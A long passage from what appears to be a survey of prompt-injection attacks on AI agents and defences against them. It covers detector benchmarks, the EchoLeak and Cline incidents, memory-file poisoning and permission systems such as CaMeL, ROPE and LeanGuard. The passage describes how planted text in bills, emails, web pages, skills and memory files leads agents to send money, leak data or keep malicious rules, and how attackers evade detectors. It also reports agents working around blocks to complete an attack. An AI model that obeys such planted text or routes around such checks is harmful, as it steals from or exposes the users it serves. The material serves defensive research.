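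A weak attack can also make a defence look good. The standard attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so every defence tested on that model got a near-perfect score, whether or not it worked.

PIGuard stopped every standard attack in *AutoDojo* but caught 2% of AgentDojo attacks in Liu's study, probably because the thresholds differed. Liu got the 2% figure after raising the threshold until false alarms fell to 1%. At the default threshold, PIGuard caught about three quarters of the same attacks but also flagged a fifth of the harmless outputs. *AutoDojo* likely used the default, since the filter stopped so much ordinary work there.

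### Why filters fail when the user delegates the action

*AutoDojo* sorts user requests by how much they leave to the content the agent will read.

| Type of request | What the user decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully specified | The action and all its details | Change my address to the one given here |
| Parameter-open | The action, but not all its details | Pay the bill in this file |
| Action-open | Neither | Do everything on the to-do list at this link |

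Action-open requests were the most dangerous even without a defence. AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded on GPT-4o-mini in 88% of action-open cases, compared with 64% and 43% for the other two types. With PIGuard, revised attacks succeeded in 54% of action-open cases and 17% of fully specified ones. The action-open rates may rest on as few as 24 cases, since they are all multiples of 1/24, but the ordering was similar for other filters and on Gemini.

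Filters look for text that reads like an instruction to the agent. If the user asked the agent to change an address, a line about sending money is out of place, so the attacker has to justify it, and a filter can notice the justification. If the user asked the agent to work through a to-do list, the attacker can just add an item. The added item looks like the others, which are also instructions, and the agent already has permission to act on it. A filter that removed every instruction in the list would also remove the user's own tasks.

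The poisoned bill falls between these extremes. The user has decided to make a payment but relies on the file for the amount and account number. An extra line requesting a second transfer may stand out, but a changed account number looks like any other account number.

Three defences that restrict the agent's actions kept attack success at or below 11% for every type of request, because they do not depend on recognising the attack text.

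### Attacks on web agents

Web pages give attackers more places to plant text, which also leaves detectors with more text to search. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated system that attacks browser-operating agents and tests it on working copies of websites, including a forum and a code-hosting service. The system tracks how an agent carries out a user's task, chooses where on the site to plant text, and revises the text when an attack fails. It found 44 attacks in which the agent fully achieved the attacker's goal, such as deleting the user's account or handing over their password, and a person checked each one. In a comparison on three sites, its attacks succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 20% for a fixed attack text from *WASP*.

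The agents ran without detectors. The researchers later tested nine detectors on recorded pages, 109 clean and 817 containing attack text. Three offered the best trade-offs. Llama Guard 2 caught 16% of the attacks with no false alarms, the first Prompt Guard caught 22% and flagged 2% of clean pages, and DataSentinel caught 32% and flagged 5.5%. A ProtectAI detector caught 90% but also flagged 98% of clean pages. The researchers note that the results reported from each detector's own evaluation were near-perfect.

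The surrounding page made a large difference to detection rates, much as the surrounding text did for PIGuard. Llama Guard 2 caught 53% of the attack texts when given them alone, but 16% when they were inside a page. DataSentinel caught 1% of the texts when given them alone and 32% when they were inside a page.

The detectors missed most of these attacks even though the attacker had adapted them only to the agent and was not trying to evade detection. However, the 817 pages were made by inserting 79 attack texts in turn into only 31 recorded pages, and some of those texts never led to a complete attack. Also, Llama Guard is a general filter for harmful content and was not designed to detect planted instructions.

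*WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that text detectors rely on explicit instructions to recognize attacks in web text. One of the best detectors, which asks GPT-4o whether a text contains a malicious instruction, caught more than 90% of two kinds of attack that contained explicit instructions. No text detector caught more than 8% of the attacks without them, such as page elements that collect the user's personal details. A classifier trained on *WASP*'s texts caught 90% of those texts but none of the other attacks.

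They also rewrote *WASP*'s attack texts to remove explicit instructions, and the GPT-4o detector's catch rate fell from 70% to 36%. They measured only detection and didn't test the rewritten texts on an agent, so some might no longer have worked as attacks.

### Attackers with more feedback

*AutoDojo*'s attacker learns only how often an attack succeeded. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) gave attackers much more information in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They tested twelve defences, including four detectors placed in front of an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro. An automated search received each detector's verdict and confidence score after every attempt. It achieved the attacker's goal more than 90% of the time against three of the detectors and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Human attackers in a contest with over 500 participants produced hundreds more successes.

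Many operators would not show an attacker a detector's confidence scores, but three of the four detectors are free to download, so an attacker who guesses which one an agent uses can run a copy and read its scores in private. The attacker must still test whether the text works on the agent, which takes more attempts and may attract attention. The 71% for PIGuard is best read as the result for a well-resourced attacker, and *AutoDojo*'s 28% and 4.6% as results for one with few attempts and little information. The agents also ran on different models, so feedback may not explain the whole gap.

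Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful, because they are easy to install and block some unsophisticated attacks. In the LLMail-Inject contest, where entrants could revise their emails, the defences flagged about 88% of the emails that worked on the assistant. A detector's protection therefore depends heavily on the attacker. Adding more detectors was not enough in Nasr and colleagues' tests, because attacks could get past several at once.

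Better training might not be enough, because many of the successful attack texts did not look harmful or try to override the user's request. A detector given only the text could not flag them without also flagging a lot of ordinary text.

### Can text alone settle what counts as an attack?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built pairs of emails that isolate this difficulty. In one pair, a colleague sends a supplier agreement ready for sign-off. One version adds that company policy has already authorised the user's email assistant to send acknowledgements, while the other says only that an automated reply would be fine. The two versions of Prompt Guard did little or no better than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.59.

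The researchers also varied what the user had asked for. Some users wanted only a summary of their messages, which makes the email's claim of authorisation false and means a reply would exceed what they allowed. Others told the agent to reply and confirm receipt, so it should reply regardless of the claim. A detector that reads only the email must give the same verdict in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them no matter how well it is trained.

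The AUROC figures are less informative about harm. When the user wanted only a summary, an agent running Llama 3.3 70B replied to 54% of the emails that falsely claimed authorisation, but also to 50% of the neutral ones. Even a perfect detector of false claims would therefore have failed to prevent nearly half of the unauthorised replies. The agent's main mistake was replying when the user had asked only for a summary, and the false claims made this only slightly more likely.

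The study did not test Horizon-Labs or Wolf Defender, the two detectors that did best on agents' tool outputs. It tested Prompt Guard 2, which caught more than half of the attacks on both agent benchmarks with hardly any false alarms. A detector can evidently be fairly good at recognising planted commands but close to useless against false claims.

Horizon-Labs caught every attack on tau-bench at a 1% false-positive rate, so text alone is sometimes enough to identify an attack. The attacks there were instructions inside product names, and there is no legitimate reason for a product name to contain an instruction, whatever the user asked for. The argument that text alone isn't enough applies only to text that an honest author might also have written, such as an approval, an item on a to-do list or a supplier's new bank details. None of these studies measures how many real attacks use text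 of that kind.

One possible remedy is to show the detector the user's request. Liu tried this with two general language models as judges, which caught between 54% and 78% of the attacks on the agent benchmarks, less than Horizon-Labs. Sheltron's score on AgentDojo fell from 20% to 9% when it was given the request, though its documentation does not describe this use. These are weak tests, because a detector can recognise most of those attacks without the request. The paired emails would be a better test, because the right answer for them depends on the request. Even then, the request could not show whether a supplier has really changed banks.

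A good detector of planted commands gives attackers a reason to switch to claims like these. When Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian let an automated attacker revise the false context around a request, the attacker succeeded 96.7% of the time against an email assistant that had resisted more than 99% of fixed attacks. Liu tested Horizon-Labs only on fixed attacks and therefore describes the study's catch rates as upper bounds.

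## How has harm occurred in agents that had detection in place?

Harm can occur when a detector misses an attack, or when it flags an attack but nothing stops it. Most of the evidence for both comes from laboratories. EchoLeak, a missed attack, worked on a live Microsoft product, but nobody is known to have used it against a customer. Real harm occurred in February 2026 at Cline, a company that makes a coding agent. Cline left warnings about a flaw unanswered for weeks, and a third party then put unwanted software on users' computers.

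### EchoLeak, a missed attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's emails, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal some of this data by sending an employee one email. The attack worked when the employee asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the email as a source. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything.

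Copilot had a classifier meant to recognise injected instructions and keep them from reaching the language model. Ravia (2025) reports in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that the attack email got past it because it read like an ordinary request to the employee. Ravia, who heads the team that found the flaw, considers such text hard but not impossible to detect, and says developers have few realistic attacks to train a classifier on. Prompt Guard had the same difficulty with Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's paired emails, which an honest colleague could also have written.

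After getting past the classifier, the attacker still had to get the data out. Copilot could not send emails, so the data had to leave in its written answer, hidden in a web address that the employee's browser would load automatically. Microsoft removed outside links from Copilot's answers and let the browser load images only from approved sites, but the researchers found a gap in each control. A working link filter would have kept the data inside the company even though the classifier had missed the email. If only the browser rule had worked, the attacker would have needed the employee to click a link.

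Any data in Copilot's context could have leaked this way, including the chat history, the documents and messages Copilot had retrieved, and preloaded details such as the names of the user and the organisation. The employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, but this is the company's own assurance, and a victim would have had little to notice. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, also report no evidence that anyone used the attack outside research. They call it the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system, but they are referring to the researchers' own demonstration.

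Aim Security reported the flaw privately in January, and Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, a month before the public announcement. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* notes that Microsoft rated the flaw critical and told customers they did not need to do anything. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips some kinds of links and embedded images from incoming external content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to keep external messages out of certain answers. Neither change depends on the classifier recognising the email as an attack.

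Two months after the EchoLeak fix, Microsoft (2025) said in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* that it does not rely on blocking every injection. It also blocks known routes for stealing data and looks for variants when somebody reports a route, such as the leak through images that the researcher Johann Rehberger reported. EchoLeak also used an image, so blocking a route only helps if the block covers all the variants.

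Researchers have also demonstrated leaks in other products. Kale and Vishwanath mention an agent that published data from private GitHub repositories after reading a public bug report, and a Slack assistant that leaked content from private channels.

### Why attacks succeeded against three defences

Qin, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *AIRGuard*, sorted successful attacks on defended agents by what had gone wrong. They used 91 attacks from AgentTrap, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions or scripts in the skills and other resources an agent uses. The three defences, ARGUS, MELON and AIRGuard, all check the agent's actions. ARGUS checks whether trustworthy evidence supports an action, and MELON compares the agent's actions with those in a second run with the user's request hidden. AIRGuard, which Qin and colleagues built, checks whether the user's task or a trusted policy authorises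 the action.

The table shows how many of the 91 attacks succeeded against each of two agents. The counts without a defence are calculated from the published percentages.

| Defence | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.3-codex | Main causes, both agents together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 58 | |
| AIRGuard | 8 | 9 | In 11 of 17, it did not recognise the decisive action as part of an attack |
| MELON | 17 | 24 | In 29 of 41, it let the decisive action through |
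| ARGUS | 20 | 23 | In 22 of 43, it blocked part of the attack but the rest succeeded; in 19, it never intervened |

Across the three defences, at least 59 of the 101 successful attacks went undetected, and at least 22 succeeded after being partially blocked. Better detection alone would not have stopped those 22.

With GPT-5.4-mini, more attacks succeeded under ARGUS and MELON than with no defence. At least eight of the 20 successes under ARGUS must therefore have been in cases where the undefended agent did no harm. Agents vary from run to run, so the increase may be due to chance, but some of the scoring is also doubtful. In one of the paper's case studies, an agent under ARGUS refused the planted instructions and made no tool calls, yet the run was scored as a successful attack. In another, the malicious script stopped with an error, but the run was still counted as a success.

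Qin and colleagues designed AIRGuard and also classified the failures, so the table is better evidence that missed attacks and partial blocks both happen than it is of how the defences rank.

### Blocks that do not contain the attack

An agent that meets an obstacle usually looks for another way to finish its task, which can defeat a block that covers only one action. For example, after a tool filter removed an agent's email tool, the agent sent the attacker a calendar invitation instead. Qin and colleagues similarly attribute many of ARGUS's failures to protection that often didn't hold after ARGUS had intervened or when the attack took a different path.

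One case study shows how persistent an agent can be. The user wanted a slide added to a presentation, and the script supplied for the job also inserted a hidden note. Under ARGUS, the agent's first attempt failed because the presentation file was missing. The agent then created a basic presentation, ran the script again and produced a file containing the note. It was working around an ordinary error rather than a block, but an agent that mistakes a block for an error may respond the same way.

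In the same case, AIRGuard blocked the agent from running any scripts because the task had not authorized it to. It also denied two attempts to read the whole workspace. The agent then reported that it could not complete the task. Blocking a whole kind of action left the agent no other way to carry out the attacker's goal, but the user did not get the slide either.

AIRGuard also records earlier actions and blocked attempts, and can treat a step more strictly because of them. For example, sending data to a website is more suspicious if the agent has just read a password. Qin and colleagues did not measure how much this record contributes to the results.

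Blocking part of an attack sometimes seems to be enough to prevent the harm. In one case, the attacker wanted the agent to present a supplier ranking as authoritative even though it came from unreliable documents. AIRGuard denied the first of eight file reads and allowed the other seven, and the agent never produced the ranking. Qin and colleagues attribute this to the block, but with only one run, it is hard to tell whether the agent would have produced it anyway.

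### Flags that come after the action

Some monitors watch what happens on the computer instead of what the agent writes. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a skill tells an agent to run a script. The agent's log contains one line, recording that the script ran successfully. The operating system's records show that the script opened the user's private key and then connected to an outside server. The paper's monitoring system, also called AgentSpy, raises an alert for each of these events.

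AgentSpy is meant for checking a skill before people rely on it, so it runs the agent in an isolated virtual machine and deliberately lets any attack finish; its alerts do not stop anything. If a similar monitor watched an agent doing real work, an alert's usefulness would depend on which step triggered it. The alert about the private key comes just before the upload, so a fast enough block might still prevent the leak, but an alert triggered by deleting a file comes too late to save the file.

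Bühler and colleagues tested AgentSpy on five attacks that work through a script supplied with a skill. For each attack, they ran the task five times with the instruction to use the script and five times without it. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the instruction. AgentSpy flagged 14 of those 18 (78%) but did not reduce the harm. It raised no alerts in the other 32 runs, though with so few runs the true false-alarm rate could still be several per cent.

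All four misses involved the same attack. The script changed the settings of Git, a program that tracks versions of code, to add the attacker's server to the places where the agent could later send the project. This broke none of AgentSpy's rules, because the agent was allowed to change files in that folder and the change used no network connection. The change had done no damage yet, and AgentSpy would raise an alert only if the agent later sent code to the new address. By then, the code would be on its way to the attacker. The agent never sent code there in the experiment.

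A rule against adding servers during tasks that don't call for it could catch this attack earlier. Bühler and colleagues suggest such a rule but did not include it in the general set of rules, because adding a server is harmful only in some tasks.

A flag that comes too late to prevent harm in one run can still protect other people. If AgentSpy catches a malicious skill in a virtual machine, a company can decide not to install it. This works only if the attack is visible during the test, and the changed Git setting was not.

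### Planted text that the agent notices and leaves in place

Many agents keep the user's preferences, project rules and other notes in text files between sessions. If an attacker's instruction gets into one of these files, the agent may read it again in every later session. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents followed such instructions and how often the text was still in the files afterwards.

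Researchers created the workspace of a fictional software engineer and planted one of three rules in its memory files. The first rule required every new Python file to include code that prints the user's private key. The second required the agent to install an old version of a software package with known security flaws, and the third required it to recommend a particular credit card whenever the user asked about money.

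Each trial had three sessions. The agent worked on a task to which the rule applied in the first and last sessions, and on an unrelated task in the middle one, during which it might tidy up its files. In the table, "followed" is the share of trials in which the agent obeyed the rule in the first and last sessions, and "left" is the share in which the rule was still in the memory files at the end. Each figure comes from ten trials.

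| Model | Private key: followed | Left | Old package: followed | Left | Credit card: followed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0%, 0% | 100% | 70%, 90% | 100% | 0%, 0% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60%, 100% | 100% | 80%, 10% | 100% | 10%, 0% | 60% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0%, 0% | 20% | 80%, 10% | 100% | 100%, 90% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30%, 0% | 0% | 0%, 0% | 100% | 40%, 20% | 50% |

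Opus never followed the rules about the private key or the credit card, but it left planted rules in place more often than any other model, in 97% of trials on average. In one example with the credit card rule, it told the user that the lines looked like a prompt injection, ignored them and asked whether it should delete them. The sessions used fixed prompts, so nobody accepted the offer. A real user might have, so the 97% figure may overstate how often the rules would remain in practice.

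Opus failed differently with the old package. It installed the package in most trials, probably because the instruction looked like normal project setup. Its 100% persistence there mostly reflects an attack it did not notice. In a further experiment with two different rules in each trial, Opus followed the planted rules least often of the four models (18%) but again had the highest persistence rate (93%).

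Leaving the text in place is dangerous if a less careful model reads it later. Gadgil and colleagues give the example of a user who switches to a cheaper model for the rest of the session because their usage allowance is running out. In the trials shown in the table, Opus always left the private key rule in the file, and Haiku followed that rule in 80% of the sessions where it applied. In the further experiment, Haiku followed it in only 30% of trials when it came after the credit card rule. Gadgil and colleagues did not test switching models within a trial.

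Haiku followed the private key rule more often in the last session than in the first. By then, the code it had written earlier was part of the project, and Gadgil and colleagues think this made the same code look less suspicious. Deleting the rule from memory at that point would have left the copy in the project. The persistence rate covers only the memory files, so it does not count such copies.

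An agent that edits its own memory can remove an attack or make it worse. Both GPT models usually deleted the private key rule, and in the published examples they replaced it with a rule against exposing secrets. But GPT-5.2 did not recognise the package instruction as an attack. In one example it moved the instruction into the most trusted file in the workspace and left the installation to the user. Because it never ran the installation, its score for that attack was 0%.

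These are laboratory results, and every trial began with the rule already in the file. When Gadgil and colleagues tried to make agents write such rules into their own memory after reading outside content, they rarely succeeded. But a user can introduce a rule by copying someone else's configuration. Gadgil and colleagues also cite a report by the security company Snyk on malicious skills that altered agents' memory files outside the laboratory.

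The success measure also counts attacks that have not caused harm. For example, code that prints a private key gives an attacker nothing until somebody runs it and the attacker sees the output.

### Warnings that nobody acted on

A detector may send its flag to a program that blocks the text or to a person. Microsoft's Prompt Shields classifier can do both. The application that uses it has to block the flagged prompt or take some other defensive action, and the alert can also appear in a portal for the company's security team to review. An alert in the portal prevents harm only if someone reads it in time and responds correctly.

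The team may also give an alert too low a priority. SANS, which trains security staff, describes the debrief after an AI carried out an attack. The defenders had received alerts, but these "did not rise to the right level." The target was not an AI agent, so this is only indirect evidence, but an agent's operator can make the same mistake. SANS recommends severity rules for slow attacks in which no single event looks critical.

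The Cline incident has a fuller public record. Cline's developers used an AI agent to sort bug reports on GitHub. *Clinejection* (Willison, 2026) explains that the agent ran whenever anyone opened a report and had permission to run commands. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that a stranger could take control of the agent with text in a report's title. The attacker could then reach the credentials Cline used to publish new versions of its product.

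| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline's developers add the vulnerable automation |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately to Cline |
| 8 January | Khan sends a follow-up email and gets no reply |
| 18 January | Khan tries to message Cline's chief executive and gets no reply |
| 7 February | Khan sends a final email and gets no reply |
| 9 February | Khan publishes the flaw. Within 30 minutes, Cline removes the automation and starts replacing its credentials |
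| 17 February, 3:26 am Pacific time | Somebody uses a credential that Cline had failed to cancel to publish an unauthorised version |
| 17 February, 11:30 am | Cline marks that version as one users should not install |

*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury and Raptor, 2026) gives the date of the vulnerable automation and classifies the incident as a supply-chain attack through prompt injection. A reply to a post by LWN, a Linux news site, quotes Khan's list of his attempts to reach Cline. Cline acknowledges that it did not address his report until he made it public. The clock times are in SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, which takes them from the official security notice.

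The unauthorised version silently installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, on users' computers. The Hacker News (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads in eight hours. Fewer people may have been affected, because automated systems also download packages. The article also reports an assessment that the overall impact was low because OpenClaw is not malicious. Bargury and Raptor think the person behind the release may have been demonstrating a weakness. Even so, users got software they had not agreed to install, and someone with the same credential could have sent them much more harmful software.

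Khan's report described a weakness rather than an attack in progress, so it gave Cline much more time to respond than a detector's flag normally would. Cline took no action for 39 days, then deleted the wrong credential. The fix looked complete because the page staff checked listed no active credentials, but that page did not show the exposed one, which worked for another eight days.

Cline's response on 17 February came after the damage had started, but it still helped. Cline published a clean version, warned users against the bad one and cancelled the exposed credential. It also changed its publishing system to support a different way of proving that a release is genuine. Anyone who had already installed the bad version still had to find OpenClaw on their computer and remove it.

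## Can harm be prevented without recognising the attack?

A rule that holds back payments to new accounts can protect the user's $900 without anyone recognising the attack. System-level defences apply the same idea more widely by limiting what the agent may do, regardless of what it has read. *AutoDojo* points out that these defences need a clear specification of the actions the user intended. A request to pay the bill in a file gives only part of that specification, because the payee and the amount come from the file.

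### Choosing the tools in advance

The simplest of these defences is AgentDojo's tool filter. Before the agent reads any outside text, the model lists the tools the user's request needs, and the software removes the rest. If the user only wants to know the amount of a bill, the agent keeps the tool that reads files and loses the one that sends money. Planted text then cannot cause a transfer, however persuasive it is.

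The filter prevents the agent from using any tool the model left out. This protects the user only if the model can choose the right tools from the request alone and those tools are not enough to carry out the attack. Paying a bill takes both the file tool and the payment tool, so the agent can still send the $900. Debenedetti and colleagues found that the tools for the user's task were also enough for the attack in 17% of AgentDojo's cases.

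With GPT-4o as the agent, the filter still lowered the attack success rate to 7.5%. It did well because many of the benchmark's user tasks only read data, while the attacks have to change something. Debenedetti and colleagues also describe a weakness that AgentDojo does not test. When a user gives the agent several tasks in one conversation, text planted during a harmless task stays in the context and could take effect once a later task gives the agent the tools the attack needs.

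### Permissions for a single task

A finer restriction limits the arguments of each call as well as the choice of tool. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model turns the user's request into a list of rules, such as permission to read one particular file. A program checks every proposed call against the rules and blocks any that no rule allows. The agent receives an error message with the reason and can carry on with the task.

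The rules often have to change as the agent learns more. For the poisoned bill, the first rules might allow the agent only to read the file, since the request names no payee. Once the agent has read it, the language model proposes a rule that allows a $100 payment to the supplier's account. But the model has now read the attacker's lines too, so it may also propose a rule that allows the $900 payment. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether the new rules allow any call that the old ones did not. New rules that only remove permissions take effect at once, while any that add permissions need approval.

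The system automatically accepts a new policy P′ only when A(P′) ⊆ A(P), where A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows. Shi and colleagues call this guarantee monotonic confinement, meaning that the agent's permissions cannot grow without approval. Whether this prevents the $900 loss depends on the approver, who has to tell the supplier's account from the attacker's when both come from the same file. It also depends on the first policy, because if that policy already allowed payments to any account, the solver would find no expansion to report.

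On AgentDojo, Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%. To imitate a careless user, the researchers set it to approve every policy expansion automatically, so monotonic confinement restricted nothing. The 1.0% is therefore mainly evidence that the language model chose good rules. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of policy updates needed approval.

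### Fixing the plan before reading the data

CaMeL, a 2025 design by some of the researchers behind AgentDojo, keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it splits the agent in two. A planning model sees the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but never a tool output. It writes a short program, which for the bill would have three steps:

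1. Read the file.
2. Ask the second model to extract the payee and the amount.
3. Send that amount to that payee.

The second model, called the quarantined model, reads the untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from.

The attacker's lines cannot add a second transfer, because the planning model never reads those lines and the program contains only one transfer. This guarantee is called control-flow integrity. Untrusted text can still influence which of the program's existing branches the agent follows, and it can change the values the program uses. If the attacker's lines lead the quarantined model to return the attacker's account and $900, the planned transfer sends that amount to the attacker.

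CaMeL guards against changed values with security policies, which the interpreter checks before each tool call. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an altered recipient address as an example of what these checks can catch. A policy might require that a payee come from the user or the user's address book. That would keep the $900 in the account, but would also stop the $100 payment if the supplier's account number appears only in the bill.

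These protections depend on the interpreter tracking every value correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite other researchers who found a gap in the tracking. A value can keep its trusted label even when untrusted text determines whether the program changes it.

### When one agent instructs another

A group of agents can lose control-flow integrity even if each of them has it. Suppose a coordinating agent has one agent read files and another make payments, and all three use CaMeL. The coordinator's program copies the text of the bill from the file agent into a message asking the payment agent to pay. The payment agent treats the whole message as its user's request, so its planning model treats the attacker's lines as a trusted instruction and may plan a second transfer.

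Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering and demonstrate it with GPT-5.2. They asked three CaMeL agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack, with an instruction planted in the applicant database. The notification agent sent the summary to the colleague and also emailed it to an outside address. The researchers also prove that if users can ask an agent to pass one tool's result to another tool or agent, any hierarchy of two or more such agents lacks control-flow integrity as a whole once one tool returns untrusted text.

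The repair, Multi-CaMeL, divides each message between agents into two parts. One is a written instruction, which must not depend on any tool output. The other is a set of named values that the receiving agent's program can use but its planning model cannot see. For example, the coordinator would tell the payment agent to pay the given amount to the given account, and pass the amount and account separately. Parameterised queries solved SQL injection with the same separation. David C doubts that language models can ever have an equivalent, but that doubt concerns a model that reads both instructions and data, and Multi-CaMeL's planning models don't read the data.

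The researchers tested it by dividing AgentDojo's tools among several agents and running 949 attacked cases on each of five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with Multi-CaMeL. Ordinary CaMeL accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and the last two figures differ by only about nine successes in 4,745 runs. The benchmark's attacks were not written to cross from one agent to another, and attacks that were might succeed much more often against agents with ordinary CaMeL. The researchers also set no policies on values, so the guarantee they tested would not cover a changed account number on the bill.

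### Limiting where a payee can come from

Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, let the agent plan freely and check only the values that could do damage. Their system works in four steps:

1. Once for each environment, the developers list every tool that changes something, its sensitive parameters, and a default rule for where each value may come from.
2. For each task, a language model adjusts those rules after reading the user's request, but no outside text.
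3. As the agent works, software labels text by origin, using facts the platform controls, such as an email's authenticated sender or the bank's own record of past payments.
4. Before any call that changes something, a program checks that each sensitive value appears in full in text from an accepted origin.

An agent deceived by the poisoned bill can still propose the $900 transfer, but the check refuses it because the attacker's account number appears only in the bill. The supplier's account passes the check if the user typed the number, or if the task's rule accepts the bank's records and they show an earlier payment to that account. Otherwise, ROPE refuses to pay the supplier too. In one test with no attack, an agent downloaded an electricity bill and tried to pay it, but ROPE refused the payment because the account number appeared only in the bill.

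ROPE guarantees that a value found only in text an attacker can write never reaches a parameter that has an origin rule, so rewording the attack cannot get such a value accepted. The proof assumes that the platform's origin labels are true, that its protected records contain only trusted values, and that the developers' list includes every dangerous parameter. It does not cover whether the agent uses an accepted value as the user wanted, so planted text might still make the agent pay the right supplier twice.

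On AgentDyn, ROPE kept attack success between 0.2% and 0.3% for four agent models, and *AutoDojo*'s revised attacks hardly changed this. They were much more effective against DRIFT, a defence in which a language model judges whether a departure from the plan fits the user's intent. With Qwen3-235B as the agent, attack success rose from 7.1% to 28.5%. Ma and colleagues attribute such failures to judges having to read the attacker's text, whereas ROPE's final check does not interpret that text.

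### Checking each call against formal rules

In *LeanGuard*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) write an agent's rules in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Their guard intercepts every call the agent proposes and evaluates it using the application's own data and a log of earlier events, without counting anything in a tool output as evidence.

Before the agent can pay the bill, the rules might require that it has read the file and that the user has confirmed the exact payee and amount on a trusted screen. An attacker could not satisfy the second rule by planting a statement that the user has already agreed, and the user's confirmation of a $100 payment to the supplier could not authorise a $900 payment to someone else. If the guard lacks a fact it needs to check a rule, it denies the call.

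The researchers proved that every call the guard allows satisfies the written rules, but not that the rules are the right ones. For one of their two benchmarks, a language model drafted the rules from a written policy and people corrected them by hand. The proofs would not reveal any mistakes left in those rules. The guarantee also assumes that the guard receives accurate facts and that every consequential call passes through it.

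In tests with five Qwen models on DTap, a benchmark that simulates business applications, the guard reduced the success rate of planted attacks from 22.3% to 3.8%. Much of this reduction came from a very strict configuration that let agents read data but not change it, so the guard also blocked changes that users wanted. In the medical applications, it blocked patient registration, and most later calls then failed because there was no patient. Without the medical results, the rate fell from 15.4% to 4.5%. The telecom results are the most informative, because ordinary tasks there rarely need to change anything. Attack success fell from 13.0% to 1.2%, and agents completed as much of the users' work as before.

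### What still gets through

Instead of requesting an extra payment, an attacker could use the planted text to replace the supplier's account number or make the agent tell the user the wrong due date. The table shows each design's outcome, assuming the agent complies.

| Defence | Extra $900 transfer | Supplier's account number replaced | Wrong due date in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool filter | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
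| Progent, first policy without payments | Fails if the approver refuses the new payee | Fails only if the approver notices the wrong account | Succeeds |
| CaMeL without value policies | No second transfer, but the planned one may go to the attacker | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| CaMeL with a policy on payees, or ROPE with an origin rule on them | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| LeanGuard with a confirmation rule | Fails if the user refuses | Fails only if the user notices the wrong account | Succeeds |

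Permissions that are too broad can undo any of these protections. Ma and colleagues measured this by changing the model that adjusts ROPE's rules, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. Attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time with Claude Opus 4.8, which loosened two default rules over 60 tasks, and 5.8% of the time with Gemini 3 Flash, which loosened 67. Under a fixed policy that accepted any value found in the environment, attacks succeeded 30.6% of the time, compared with 49.6% for the undefended agent. Ignoring every change that loosened a default rule reduced the rate to zero for all the models tested, but agents then completed fewer tasks.

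The researchers also examined all 51 fixed attacks that succeeded against ROPE in their tests. ROPE had applied its rules correctly every time. In 23 of the attacks, the agent's reply recommended a hotel that the attacker was promoting, without any tool call. In 21, the harm was in the content of an action the user had requested. For example, a user asked the agent to summarise an article and send the summary to a colleague, and the agent also sent her a phishing link planted in the article. The recipient was correct, and ROPE had no rule for telling a good message from a bad one. In the other seven, the user had let a sensitive value be set entirely by text that an attacker could write.

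### Harm in the answer

Most of the attacks that LeanGuard failed to stop also did their harm through text. Over the whole DTap test, 289 attacks succeeded despite the guard, including some where the attacker addressed the agent directly. The guard allowed no call that changed anything in any of these runs, and in 158 of them it allowed no calls at all. The agents misreported the amount of a bill, asked customers for card details under a false pretext, or misstated a company's policy.

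Some of the customer-service and travel attacks need no tool call, and DTap scores them only on the agent's answer. They succeeded in 41.0% of runs without the guard and 30.2% with it. The guard does not inspect answers, so the drop may be a side effect of blocking tool calls during the run.

Shi and colleagues say Progent cannot prevent such attacks, or attacks that steer the agent towards one of several permitted choices. Debenedetti and colleagues give the example of a hotel listing that tells the agent always to recommend that hotel. The user asked for a recommendation, so a rule about permitted actions would not stop the agent from giving this one.

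Rules can still catch harmful answers that have a recognisable form. For example, a working link filter would have stopped the EchoLeak attack on Copilot. But a wrong due date for a bill looks like a correct one, so a program could catch it only by comparing it with a reliable copy of the bill.

### What detection adds

A detector reads the content, so it may flag a planted hotel promotion or phishing link that no permission rule covers, at least if the text is worded as an obvious command.

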